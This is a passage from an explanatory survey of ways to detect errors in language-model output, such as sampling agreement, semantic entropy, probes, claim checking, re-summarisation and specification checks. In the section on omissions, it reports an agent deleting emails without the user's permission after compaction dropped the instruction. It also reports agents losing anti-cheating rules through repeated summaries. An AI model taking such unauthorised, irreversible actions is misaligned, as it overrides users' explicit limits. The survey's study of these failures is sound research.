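For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles, and annotators labelled their 1,908 sentences. About 73% of the sentences contained something false, a high rate that reflects the model's age. The test scored each method by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), which summarises what share of flagged sentences are false, and what share of false sentences the method finds, as the threshold varies. Random flagging would score 0.73, and GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 0.83. SelfCheckGPT did considerably better without using those probabilities. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) later reported 0.92 for the yes-or-no version on the same passages, with Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying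 model.

The method can flag true sentences as errors. If a sentence in the original passage gives a true but minor detail that the 20 other passages leave out, none of them supports it, and it scores as badly as an invented one.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

For answers of a sentence or less, disagreement can be reduced to one number per question. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed *semantic entropy*, which takes three steps: draw several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. If p(k) is the share of the probability that belongs to group k, then

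H = −Σ p(k) · ln p(k), summed over all groups.

When token probabilities are available, p(k) comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. Otherwise, it is the group's share of the samples.

Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model or a specialised classifier judges whether they do. Suppose ten samples answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?", all in slightly different words.

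| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 0 |
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.90 |
| 10 Sydney | 0 |

The entropy in the middle row is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1). Without grouping, ten different wordings would give ln 10, or 2.30, in all three rows. Grouping removes the effect of wording, but the first and last rows still get the same value because the formula uses only the group sizes. Swapping Canberra and Sydney in the middle row wouldn't change its value either.

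In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. These models are old and fairly weak, and many of their errors varied from sample to sample.

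Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on chance. For instance, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They state that the method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception or makes systematic reasoning errors.

Requiring entailment in both directions can also split answers that a person would accept as the same. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and reported a confabulation, although the answers were compatible.

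### Asking again about single facts

Two accurate versions of a longer text may cover different facts. When Farquhar and colleagues regenerated sentences of a biography, one version might describe the person's family and the next the person's job. They therefore split each biography into single claims, had a language model write questions to which each claim would be the answer, and drew three new answers to every question. They then computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people, this entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

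ConFactCheck, the method of Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, reduces the computation needed for such questioning. Software picks out names, dates and numbers in the output, and a small model writes one question for each. The generator, or another model, answers each question at low temperature, and a further language model checks whether the new answer matches the original. In their example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked directly for the years, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the method flags only the years in the sentence.

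A second test catches answers that match by luck. It examines the probabilities of the five most likely tokens as the model answers the question again, and flags the fact if those probabilities are nearly equal. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding this test raised the AUC-PR from 0.66 to 0.73 on one set of questions and from 0.56 to 0.66 on another. The test requires token probabilities, which some commercial models do not return.

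ConFactCheck needed an average of 3.8 model calls per answer, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. With Llama-3.1-8B, the yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT was more accurate on three of four test sets. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was more accurate on one, ConFactCheck was more accurate on two, and they tied on the other. ConFactCheck's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer model calls. Its questions about randomly chosen words worked nearly as well as those about names and dates.

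One of ConFactCheck's recorded false alarms was arguably a success. A model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952, although construction ended in 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date, but this counted as a mistake because the answer key covered only the name. Other false alarms came from vague questions, such as "Who was the building named after?", that did not identify the building.

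### Errors that do not vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. For every question, they took the model's greedy answer and drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as a varying error if even one differed. A wrong answer repeated in 14 of the 15 samples therefore counted as a varying error, although a system that releases answers with high agreement would release it too.

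They then tested detection methods on each kind of error separately, using the same number of wrong answers in both tests and an equal number of right answers for comparison. These are the AUROC figures for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
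| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fell from one of the best methods to slightly worse than random scoring, with figures from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions. Much of this decline follows from the definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is close to zero, so it can hardly be higher for a self-consistent error than for a right answer. It can be lower, because samples of right answers sometimes vary. The declines in the other rows are more informative, since those methods do not compare samples and could have caught these errors. Answers that a model repeats tend to have high probabilities, whether right or wrong.

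Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of all errors. All nine models date from 2024 and do not write long chains of reasoning. Althoubi's comparison, described above, suggests that long reasoning has a similar effect to increasing model size.

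### Reading a second model's internal states

The last two rows of the table use a *probe*, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is wrong. Its input is the hidden state at the answer's last token, which is the list of numbers a language model computes for that token as it processes the text. Even this probe did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that the generator's hidden states contain less evidence of them.

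Another model may have different misconceptions. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on its hidden states. The second model does not write anything. The combined error score is

(1 − λ) · (score from the generator's probe) + λ · (score from the second model's probe),

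where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on separate labelled data.

The choice of second model affected the score. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the generator's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors in SciQ. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised this to 0.836, while adding a Llama model of that size raised it to 0.845 and adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. Size contributed more than a change of family, though the comparison included only four second models.

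The method requires labelled answers for training and access to a model's internal states, which commercial providers do not usually offer. But the probe on the large Llama model scored 0.874 by itself, almost as high as the combination, so someone using a closed generator could get most of the benefit from an open second model. A probe also works less well on unfamiliar questions. When Tan and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B probe on trivia and tested it on SciQ, its score on self-consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73. Adding the second model's probe raised the score to 0.83.

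### Agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how well agreement measures confidence, using data from 53 people in a graduate computer science course. They wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from three models of the GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and lacks the training in long reasoning that current models have.

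Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement among samples and whether the most frequent answer was right. A rank correlation of 1 means the two always rise together, and 0 means they have no such relationship. It lay between 0.20 and 0.59 in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, and was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. Samples seldom agree by chance on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but on GPQA, which has four options, at least a quarter of them always give the same answer.

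Agreement was least useful for the largest model. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its most frequent answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so releasing only high-agreement answers would have withheld almost a quarter of its answers and raised accuracy by four percentage points. With a prompt to reason step by step, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gained far more from this filter. Its accuracy was 58% overall and 72% when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

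Different prompts did not remove the errors. For 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement. A few of these questions may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. The order of the options explains some of the rest. In the shuffling test mentioned earlier, the accuracy of GPT-4.1's most frequent answer fell from 46% to 39%, and the model chose option D too rarely, whatever its text.

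Because the participants did not record the exact versions of the models, Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini both answered 48% correctly, but more of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other (89% against 82%). The repeat was too small to confirm that agreement was a weaker sign of correctness for GPT-4.1.

Ding also ran an exploratory check on three Claude models, using the same 48 questions but only ten samples each and no control over temperature. At least 80% of the samples from Claude Opus 4.7, the largest of the three, agreed on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong, and the rank correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.44 for Opus. This resembles the pattern in the GPT-4.1 family, but Sonnet's lead in overall accuracy was only two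 questions. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the check is weak evidence of how today's models behave.

On 50 GPQA questions, agreement among GPT-4.1-mini's samples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. The test was too small to show whether any of the three measures was better than the others.

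### Confident errors in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could seriously harm a patient if acted on. The researchers sampled each model repeatedly and calculated a confidence score from the entropy of its choices. The score is 100% when every sample picks the same option.

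When models answered without reference material, their confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. They made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions. On 8.0% of all questions, they made a clinically risky error with at least 80% confidence, which Wind and colleagues call "dangerous overconfidence". A system that released every answer given with at least 80% confidence would have let through about two-thirds of the high-risk errors. More accurate models were also more confident when they were wrong.

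When eight of the models answered without reference material, voting raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%. A short explanation written by a clinician reduced high-risk errors much more, from 12.0% to 2.6% across the 34 models. The clinician knew the right answers, so this is an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. Average confidence on the remaining high-risk errors was still 85.4%, which made them hard to recognise from disagreement.

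### Right answers that disagree

Withholding an answer whenever samples disagree also discards right answers. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Do I Really Know?*, using trivia questions from TriviaQA. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 79.9% of the questions correctly and 14.8% incorrectly. Withholding answers when samples disagreed reduced wrong answers to 2.1% and right answers to 58.4%, so it discarded about 1.7 right answers for every wrong one it prevented.

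The loss of right answers varied widely between models. Gemma-2-9B lost only three percentage points of right answers, while its wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 11.3%. Qwen2.5-3B kept barely a quarter of its right answers. Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to small Qwen and Llama models judging poorly whether answers agree, and suggest using a stronger model for that step. Many of these false alarms may therefore come from errors in comparing the samples rather than real disagreement between them.

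Questions with several right answers can cause false alarms even when the samples are compared perfectly. Suppose ten samples reply to "Name a river in France" with the Seine four times, and the Loire and the Rhône three times each. All ten are right, but the semantic entropy is 1.09, higher than the 0.90 for the mixture of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. Entropy rises as the answers spread out, even if they are compatible. Requests for an example, a recommendation or a plan have the same problem. Making the question more specific helps, as it did with the biographies, but does not suit requests that are meant to be open.

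Altinisik and colleagues tried to reduce needless withholding by training models to make the check themselves. In their method, VeriFY, the model answers a question, generates and answers a related one, then answers the original again and judges whether its two answers to it agree. The training examples include wrong answers, but the procedure doesn't train the model to reproduce them. With one version of the method, Llama-3.1-8B gave 75.8% right answers and 9.7% wrong ones. This keeps most of the right answers but lets through more than four times as many wrong ones as withholding on disagreement does.

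Models learned the check poorly from examples produced by a different model family. Gemma-2-9B withheld about 15% of its answers after training on its own examples, but only 1.5% after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that model families represent uncertainty differently internally.

### Calibrating agreement on labelled questions

Agreement can still be useful if its reliability on the task is known. Someone with questions whose answers are known can measure how often the model's most frequent answer is right, and use that to decide how far to trust new answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) does this with *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that returns enough candidate answers to meet a chosen error rate.

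1. Draw ten answers to each labelled question, group those that mean the same, and rank the groups from most to least frequent.
2. Record the rank of the first acceptable answer. If no sample contains one, record the position just after the last group, which is reserved for a flag meaning "none of these".
3. Sort the n recorded ranks from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold, M.
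4. For a new question, draw and rank ten answers in the same way and return the top M entries, including the flag if M reaches it.

With 99 labelled questions and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest rank. If the most frequent answer is right on 92 of the 99 questions, the 90th rank is 1, and the system returns one answer per question. If the most frequent answer is right on 85 and the second is right on another seven, the 90th rank is 2, and the system returns two. Mouzouni also reports a *reliability level*, which is the number of labelled questions with a right answer in first place divided by n + 1, or 92% in the first case. This estimates how often the top answer is right, but it is not a guaranteed minimum.

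With probability at least 1 − α, the returned list contains an acceptable answer or, if the model never produced one, carries the flag. The proof of this guarantee assumes that the new question is interchangeable with the labelled ones. Its rank is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the ranks are sorted, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model gets longer lists and more flags.

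The flag gives little information about individual questions. If seven samples answer B and three answer C, the order is B, C, flag, and a threshold of 2 returns B and C. If all ten samples answer B, the order is B, flag, and the same threshold returns B with a warning. At this threshold, the system flags every unanimous answer, right or wrong. On the three tests where GPT-4.1 had a threshold of 2, the system flagged between 72% and 90% of questions.

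On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, 98.0% of GPT-4.1's lists met the guarantee, but only 83.8% contained the right answer. On GSM8K, the threshold was 1, and the single returned answer was right 95.6% of the time. The score on TruthfulQA, a set of open questions, was higher, at 97.6%, but GPT-4.1 itself judged which answers were acceptable, so its mistakes as a judge could have raised it.

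The guarantee no longer holds when new questions differ from the labelled ones, for example because someone chose the labelled questions for their difficulty. It also fails if the provider updates the model or the system draws a different number of samples for new questions. Labelling a fresh set of questions can restore it. If only the mix of questions has changed, and by a known amount, reweighting the labelled questions can correct for the change.

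Small labelled sets limit the coverage that calibration can guarantee. With 82 labelled questions, no threshold can guarantee 99% coverage, because step 3 would require the 83rd-ranked score and there are only 82. Actual coverage can also fall below the target if the selection of labelled questions is unlucky. For scores without ties, Mouzouni calculates that with 50 labelled questions and a 90% target, actual coverage is below 85% about 11% of the time.

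Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only on average across questions. If a tenth of the questions are hard and the model gets every one of them wrong, a 90% guarantee can still hold. Self-consistent errors count towards the permitted error rate, but calibration does not identify them. On GSM8K, 4.4% of GPT-4.1's answers were wrong and were not flagged.

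## Summarising again and comparing the summaries

A system can't count matching summaries as it counts short answers, but it can compare their claims. *Re-summarisation* does this in four steps:

1. Write one or more fresh summaries of the same source. To give errors a chance to differ, change the random draw, the prompt, the order of the source's sections or the model.
2. Split every summary into separate claims.
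3. Align the claims by finding where, if anywhere, the other summaries cover the same point.
4. Flag any claim that another summary contradicts, and any claim that appears only once.

*DCR-Consistency* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do the third step without pairing up sentences. A language model compares each sentence of one text with the whole of the other and explains whether they are consistent. A second prompt turns each explanation into +1 or −1, and the score is the average, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If four of five sentences are consistent, the average is 3/5 and the score is 0.8. Re-summarisation needs the comparison in both directions, because checking the first summary's sentences against the second misses any point that only the second contains.

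Suppose the source is this invented trial report:

> The trial enrolled 412 adults with mild asthma. Over 24 weeks, the new inhaler reduced attacks by 18% compared with a dummy inhaler. It made no difference in patients who smoked. Four patients left the trial because of tremor.

A model summarises it three times.

| Point | First summary | Second summary | Third summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 412 | 412 | 412 |
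| Reduction in attacks | 28% | 18% | 18% |
| Patients who left because of tremor | not mentioned | 4 | not mentioned |
| No benefit for smokers | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The comparison flags the invented 28%, because the other two summaries contradict it. It also wrongly flags the four patients with tremor. It misses the exception for smokers, which is the sentence a doctor treating a smoker would need most, because every summary omits it.

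### Asking the source and the summary the same questions

Researchers have tested several related procedures more thoroughly than re-summarisation. One is to answer the same questions from the summary and the source, then compare the answers. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) described a version called QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Software picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes questions that have these as their answers. After filtering out poor questions, QAGS keeps 20, answers each from both texts, and averages the word overlap between each pair of answers.

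One of their examples is a summary of a rugby report.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | no answer | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

On these three questions alone, the summary would score 1/3. On 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS scores correlated at 0.55 with human judgements of accuracy, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap measure. On 239 one-sentence summaries from XSum, a collection of BBC articles, the correlation was only 0.17, but this was still the highest of the measures tested.

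Since QAGS takes its questions from the summary, it never asks about anything the summary leaves out. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions drawn from the source. Their method calculates two scores:

- *Precision* is the average overlap between the two answers to each question drawn from the summary.
- *Recall* is Σ w(q)·a(q) divided by Σ w(q), summed over the questions drawn from the source. Here a(q) is the probability that the summary contains an answer to question q, and w(q) is the question's importance.

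The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Suppose questions about the inhaler trial's size, its result, smokers and tremor have weights of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The first summary answers only the first two, so its recall is 1.4/2.2, or 0.64. The invented 28% counts as an answer because recall measures only whether the summary has one. The wrong figure would lower precision, but leaving out smokers would not.

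Scialom and colleagues compared the scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The ratings included "consistency", the share of a summary's facts that match the source, and "relevance", the balance of important and excess information.

| Questions drawn from | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| The source | 0.305 | 0.376 |
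| Both | 0.420 | 0.392 |

Questions drawn from the summary are better at finding invented claims, and questions drawn from the source are better at finding omissions. Relevance is only a rough measure of omissions, because padding lowers it too. The weights come from a model that learned which questions human-written news summaries usually answer, so it would give little weight to a question about an exception that journalists tend to leave out.

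Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, compared question-based checks of summaries with direct checks of their claims. Six language models and TextRank, an algorithm that copies two sentences from the source, summarised 6,370 BBC articles. GPT-3.5-Turbo, by then an old model, wrote yes-or-no questions about each summary and answered them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. Opposite answers mean that the texts contradict each other. If a question can be answered only from the summary, the detail is probably invented. In a separate test, the same model listed the facts in each summary and judged each one against the article.

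TextRank's summaries should have scored close to 100%, since every sentence came from the article. They scored 80% with questions and 88% with the list of facts. The language models' summaries scored 79% to 83% with questions and 85% to 90% with facts, so the checker's errors were larger than the differences it was supposed to measure. Gilhuly and Shahzad also had GPT-3.5-Turbo check each summary against itself. Its answers matched its own answer key 83% to 87% of the time, and it confirmed 87% to 93% of the facts it had just extracted. Questions were less reliable because they gave the model more chances to make a mistake. A stronger model would probably do better at both.

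### Checking each claim against the source

The second of those tests works without questions or new summaries. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) developed an earlier version for summaries of academic papers. A language model splits the summary into claims and estimates the probability that the source supports each one. The summary's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten claims at 95% each give a score of about 60%, so longer summaries are less likely to pass a fixed threshold.

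George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a collection in which each document has one accurate summary and one with a subtle error.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompting | 75.5% | 61.2% |
| A separate check of each claim | 76.2% | 71.2% |

GPT-4's gain is 28 items out of 4,000, which could be chance. The weaker ChatGPT gained ten points, but only two when it had to list and check all the claims in a single reply.

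George and Stuhlmüller also reviewed roughly a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of scientific abstracts. They agreed every time GPT-4 judged a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it judged one unsupported, so its mistakes were mostly false alarms. The real errors it found were easy to overlook, such as a slightly exaggerated result or a claim credited to two papers when only one supported it.

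A newer comparison, in *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. The method uses GPT-4o to split summaries into claims and sort them into two types. Two small classifiers check claims that the source states directly. For claims that require inference, GPT-4o writes out the premises and steps, then checks the argument. HalluTree's average balanced accuracy over five test sets was 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step about the whole text.

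Nearly all of that gain came from WiCE, a test set of claims from Wikipedia rather than summaries, where accuracy rose from 74.3% to 83.7%. On the four sets of summaries, the averages were 72.3% and 72.1%. Splitting a summary into claims shows a reader where the problem is, but in both studies it added almost nothing to the accuracy of the stronger models. A small model trained specifically for this kind of checking, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, averaged 74.4% on the same four sets.

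*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for hospital summaries that doesn't use a large language model. It breaks the summary and the patient's record into short statements, then compares numbers, dates and negations by fixed rules. Such rules would not repeat the misreadings of the model that wrote the summary, but they cover rare and specialised cases poorly.

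All these methods check only the claims a summary makes. The first inhaler summary would fail because of the 28% figure, but if that were corrected, it would pass even though it omits the exception for smokers.

### Choosing the summary that agrees with the others

A system can also compare fresh summaries to decide which one to return. In *universal self-consistency*, a model reads several of its own outputs and picks the one most consistent with the rest. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, using eight outputs from PaLM 2-L, a Google model. On GSM8K, the method did almost as well as choosing the most common answer (90.2% against 90.4%).

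For summaries, Chen and colleagues measured word overlap with a summary written by a person, using a score called ROUGE-1.

| Summary returned | Government reports | Television transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 38.8 | 30.6 |
| Most consistent of eight | 40.2 | 31.7 |
| Most detailed of eight | 42.4 | 33.0 |

Asking for the most detailed summary helped more than asking for the most consistent one. But both gains were measured with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, so they don't show that the summaries became more accurate. On the television transcripts, using more than five outputs did not improve results further. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) replaces the model's choice with a comparison of learned numerical representations of the outputs. Oh and Lee report better average results on both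 short and long answers, with at most 0.9% more computing time.

*Minimum Bayes risk selection* chooses the output that agrees best, on average, with a set of other samples. For a candidate y and samples r₁ to r_N, the score is

(1/N) · Σ u(y, r_j), summed over all N samples,

where u measures how well two outputs agree. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, the method becomes ordinary majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out. For summaries, u can be a classifier's estimate of whether one summary supports the other.

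Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, came closest to separating the effect of agreement between summaries from the effect of checking against the source. They drew 16 candidate summaries of each news article and compared them with 64 further samples from the same model. They also scored each candidate against the article with FENICE, an automatic measure of factual accuracy. The table shows how the chosen summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles scored on FIZZ, another measure that splits a summary into facts and compares them with the source. The first two columns are averages for three older models.

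| How the summary was chosen | Older models, random sampling | Older models, beam search | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice among candidates | 39.4 | 68.4 | 25.0 |
| Agreement with other samples only | 47.3 | 60.6 | 24.7 |
| Agreement and source, weighted 3 to 1 | 52.4 | 65.9 | 28.5 |
| Source only | 55.8 | 68.9 | 31.1 |

Choosing by agreement alone raised the score with random sampling, made almost no difference for Llama-3 and lowered the score with beam search, which looks for highly probable texts. Choosing by the source alone scored highest in every column. FENICE and FIZZ work in similar ways, which favours the last row. Choosing by agreement usually did better on the one accuracy measure that compares the result with a human-written summary, but that measure was the classifier also used to measure agreement.

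People also rated the factual accuracy of summaries that one of the older models wrote of 50 articles, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ordinary summaries averaged 4.79, those chosen by agreement 4.74, and those chosen by agreement and FENICE 4.87. These differences are small for 50 articles, and the raters did not see summaries chosen only by checking them against the source.

### Summaries of summaries

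Each summary in a re-summarisation check should start from the original source, because losses accumulate when each summary starts from the previous one. Software agents work in this second way on long tasks. When the record of an agent's work approaches the limit of what the model can read, a model summarises it, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, which forbade copying the original program, using the internet, and deriving their work from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Once a rule was missing, the model had no source from which to restore it in later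 summaries. Part of the increase may also come from which models were still running by the later summaries, since the models that compacted most often also dropped more rules. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what to build by rereading its own files, but the other two kinds of instruction may exist only in the conversation.

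*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression keeps general statements and discards exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time from its previous version. Other models could still predict hospital readmission from the rephrased notes about as well as from the originals, but their assignment of diagnosis codes, which depends on finer detail, got steadily worse as the rephrasing continued.

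Whether a detail survives repeated summarising can depend on its position in the text as well as its content. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one line about a favourite skincare brand through 50 sessions with the model gpt-6-luna. As the summary grew, the line moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. Between sessions 30 and 35, each new version exceeded its word limit, so the software cut off the end, and the line was lost.

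People lose information too, though not always the same kind. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarised one another's summaries of scientific studies, while a control group did not work in a chain. The chain did the most harm to the reporting of outcomes and conclusions, and less to peripheral details such as how long a study lasted.

Repetition can also change facts when the model is not asked to shorten the text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B translate a news item into Thai and back 100 times. The story of a lorry driver fined for losing his load became one about a small car that received compensation after hitting a rock.

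If the first summary in such a chain drops a rule, a checker can detect the omission only by comparing a summary with the original. Comparing the tenth summary with the ninth won't reveal it, because the rule is missing from both.

### Omissions that fresh summaries share

Summaries made directly from the same source can still all leave out the same thing. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such omissions occur in a single summary. They placed instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in records of about 100,000 tokens, then shortened the records with several methods, two of which did not use a language model to write a summary. On average, 17% of the instructions remained.

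Such omissions affected an agent's behaviour in a separate experiment. The agent had to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting any. It deleted none before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

Fresh summaries would help less if they omitted the same things. If each of five summaries had an independent 17% chance of including an instruction, at least one would include it 61% of the time. If all five kept and dropped the same instructions, the figure would stay at 17%. The study did not summarise the same record repeatedly, so it can't show where real models fall between these figures. But GPT-5.4-mini retained 98% of instructions in one setting and 6.7% in another, so retention depends heavily on the material, and two summaries of the same material are likely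 to omit some of the same instructions.

A separate search of the source worked much better. A model extracted the user's standing instructions from the full record, and the system attached them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions in all three main settings, while just telling the summariser to look for them preserved less than 40% in long chat records. Like questions drawn from the source, the search has the advantage of starting from what the summary should contain. However, someone must decide in advance which kind of information matters.

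No study appears to have measured how many errors re-summarisation finds beyond those that a direct check against the source would find. An experiment could use documents in which experts have marked every important fact and exception, along with summaries whose inventions and omissions are known. With the same amount of computation for each, it would compare four checks:

- checking each claim against the source;
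- the same check plus questions drawn from the source;
- the same check plus fresh summaries by the same model;
- the same check plus fresh summaries by a different model.

The experiment should count the additional inventions and omissions each check finds, the true claims it wrongly flags, and how often two summaries omit the same fact. If each summary omits 20% of the important facts and the omissions are independent, 4% of the facts will be missing from both. If the summaries always omit the same facts, that figure rises to 20%, and comparing them will reveal none of the gaps.

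## Describing an output back without seeing the request

Programs and formal statements allow a more direct comparison than summaries do, because they are written in response to a request in ordinary language. *Re-abstraction* compares that request with a description of the output written without access to the request. Most tests of it use formal specifications, which few users can read and which a proof checker takes as given.

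### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A *specification* states precisely what a program or proof must establish. Verification software can prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, but it does not consider the original request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

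The same problem arises in mathematics when a model *formalises* a question, which means translating it into a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam question in which the task is to prove that a sequence is arithmetic (each term differs from the one before by the same amount). A model translated the question into Lean, one of these languages, and listed the conclusion among the assumptions. Lean would then accept a trivial proof that leaves the original question unanswered.

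Such mismatches are common. Bursuc and colleagues (2025) read the specifications in their own set of programming tasks and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated. In *ITPEVAL*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) had models translate theorem statements from one proof language into another. Lean accepted 322 translated competition problems as well formed, but software could prove only 174 of them (54%) equivalent to the reference version. Some of the other 148 may also be equivalent, because the proof search was limited.

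### How claimcheck compares the two

The obvious check is to show a model the request and the specification together and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues argue that the request then gives the answer away, since a model that has just read "sort a list" expects a specification about sorting and tends to find one. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two separate calls:

1. A *describer* receives the formal statement and any definitions needed to read it, but not the request. It writes in English what the statement guarantees.
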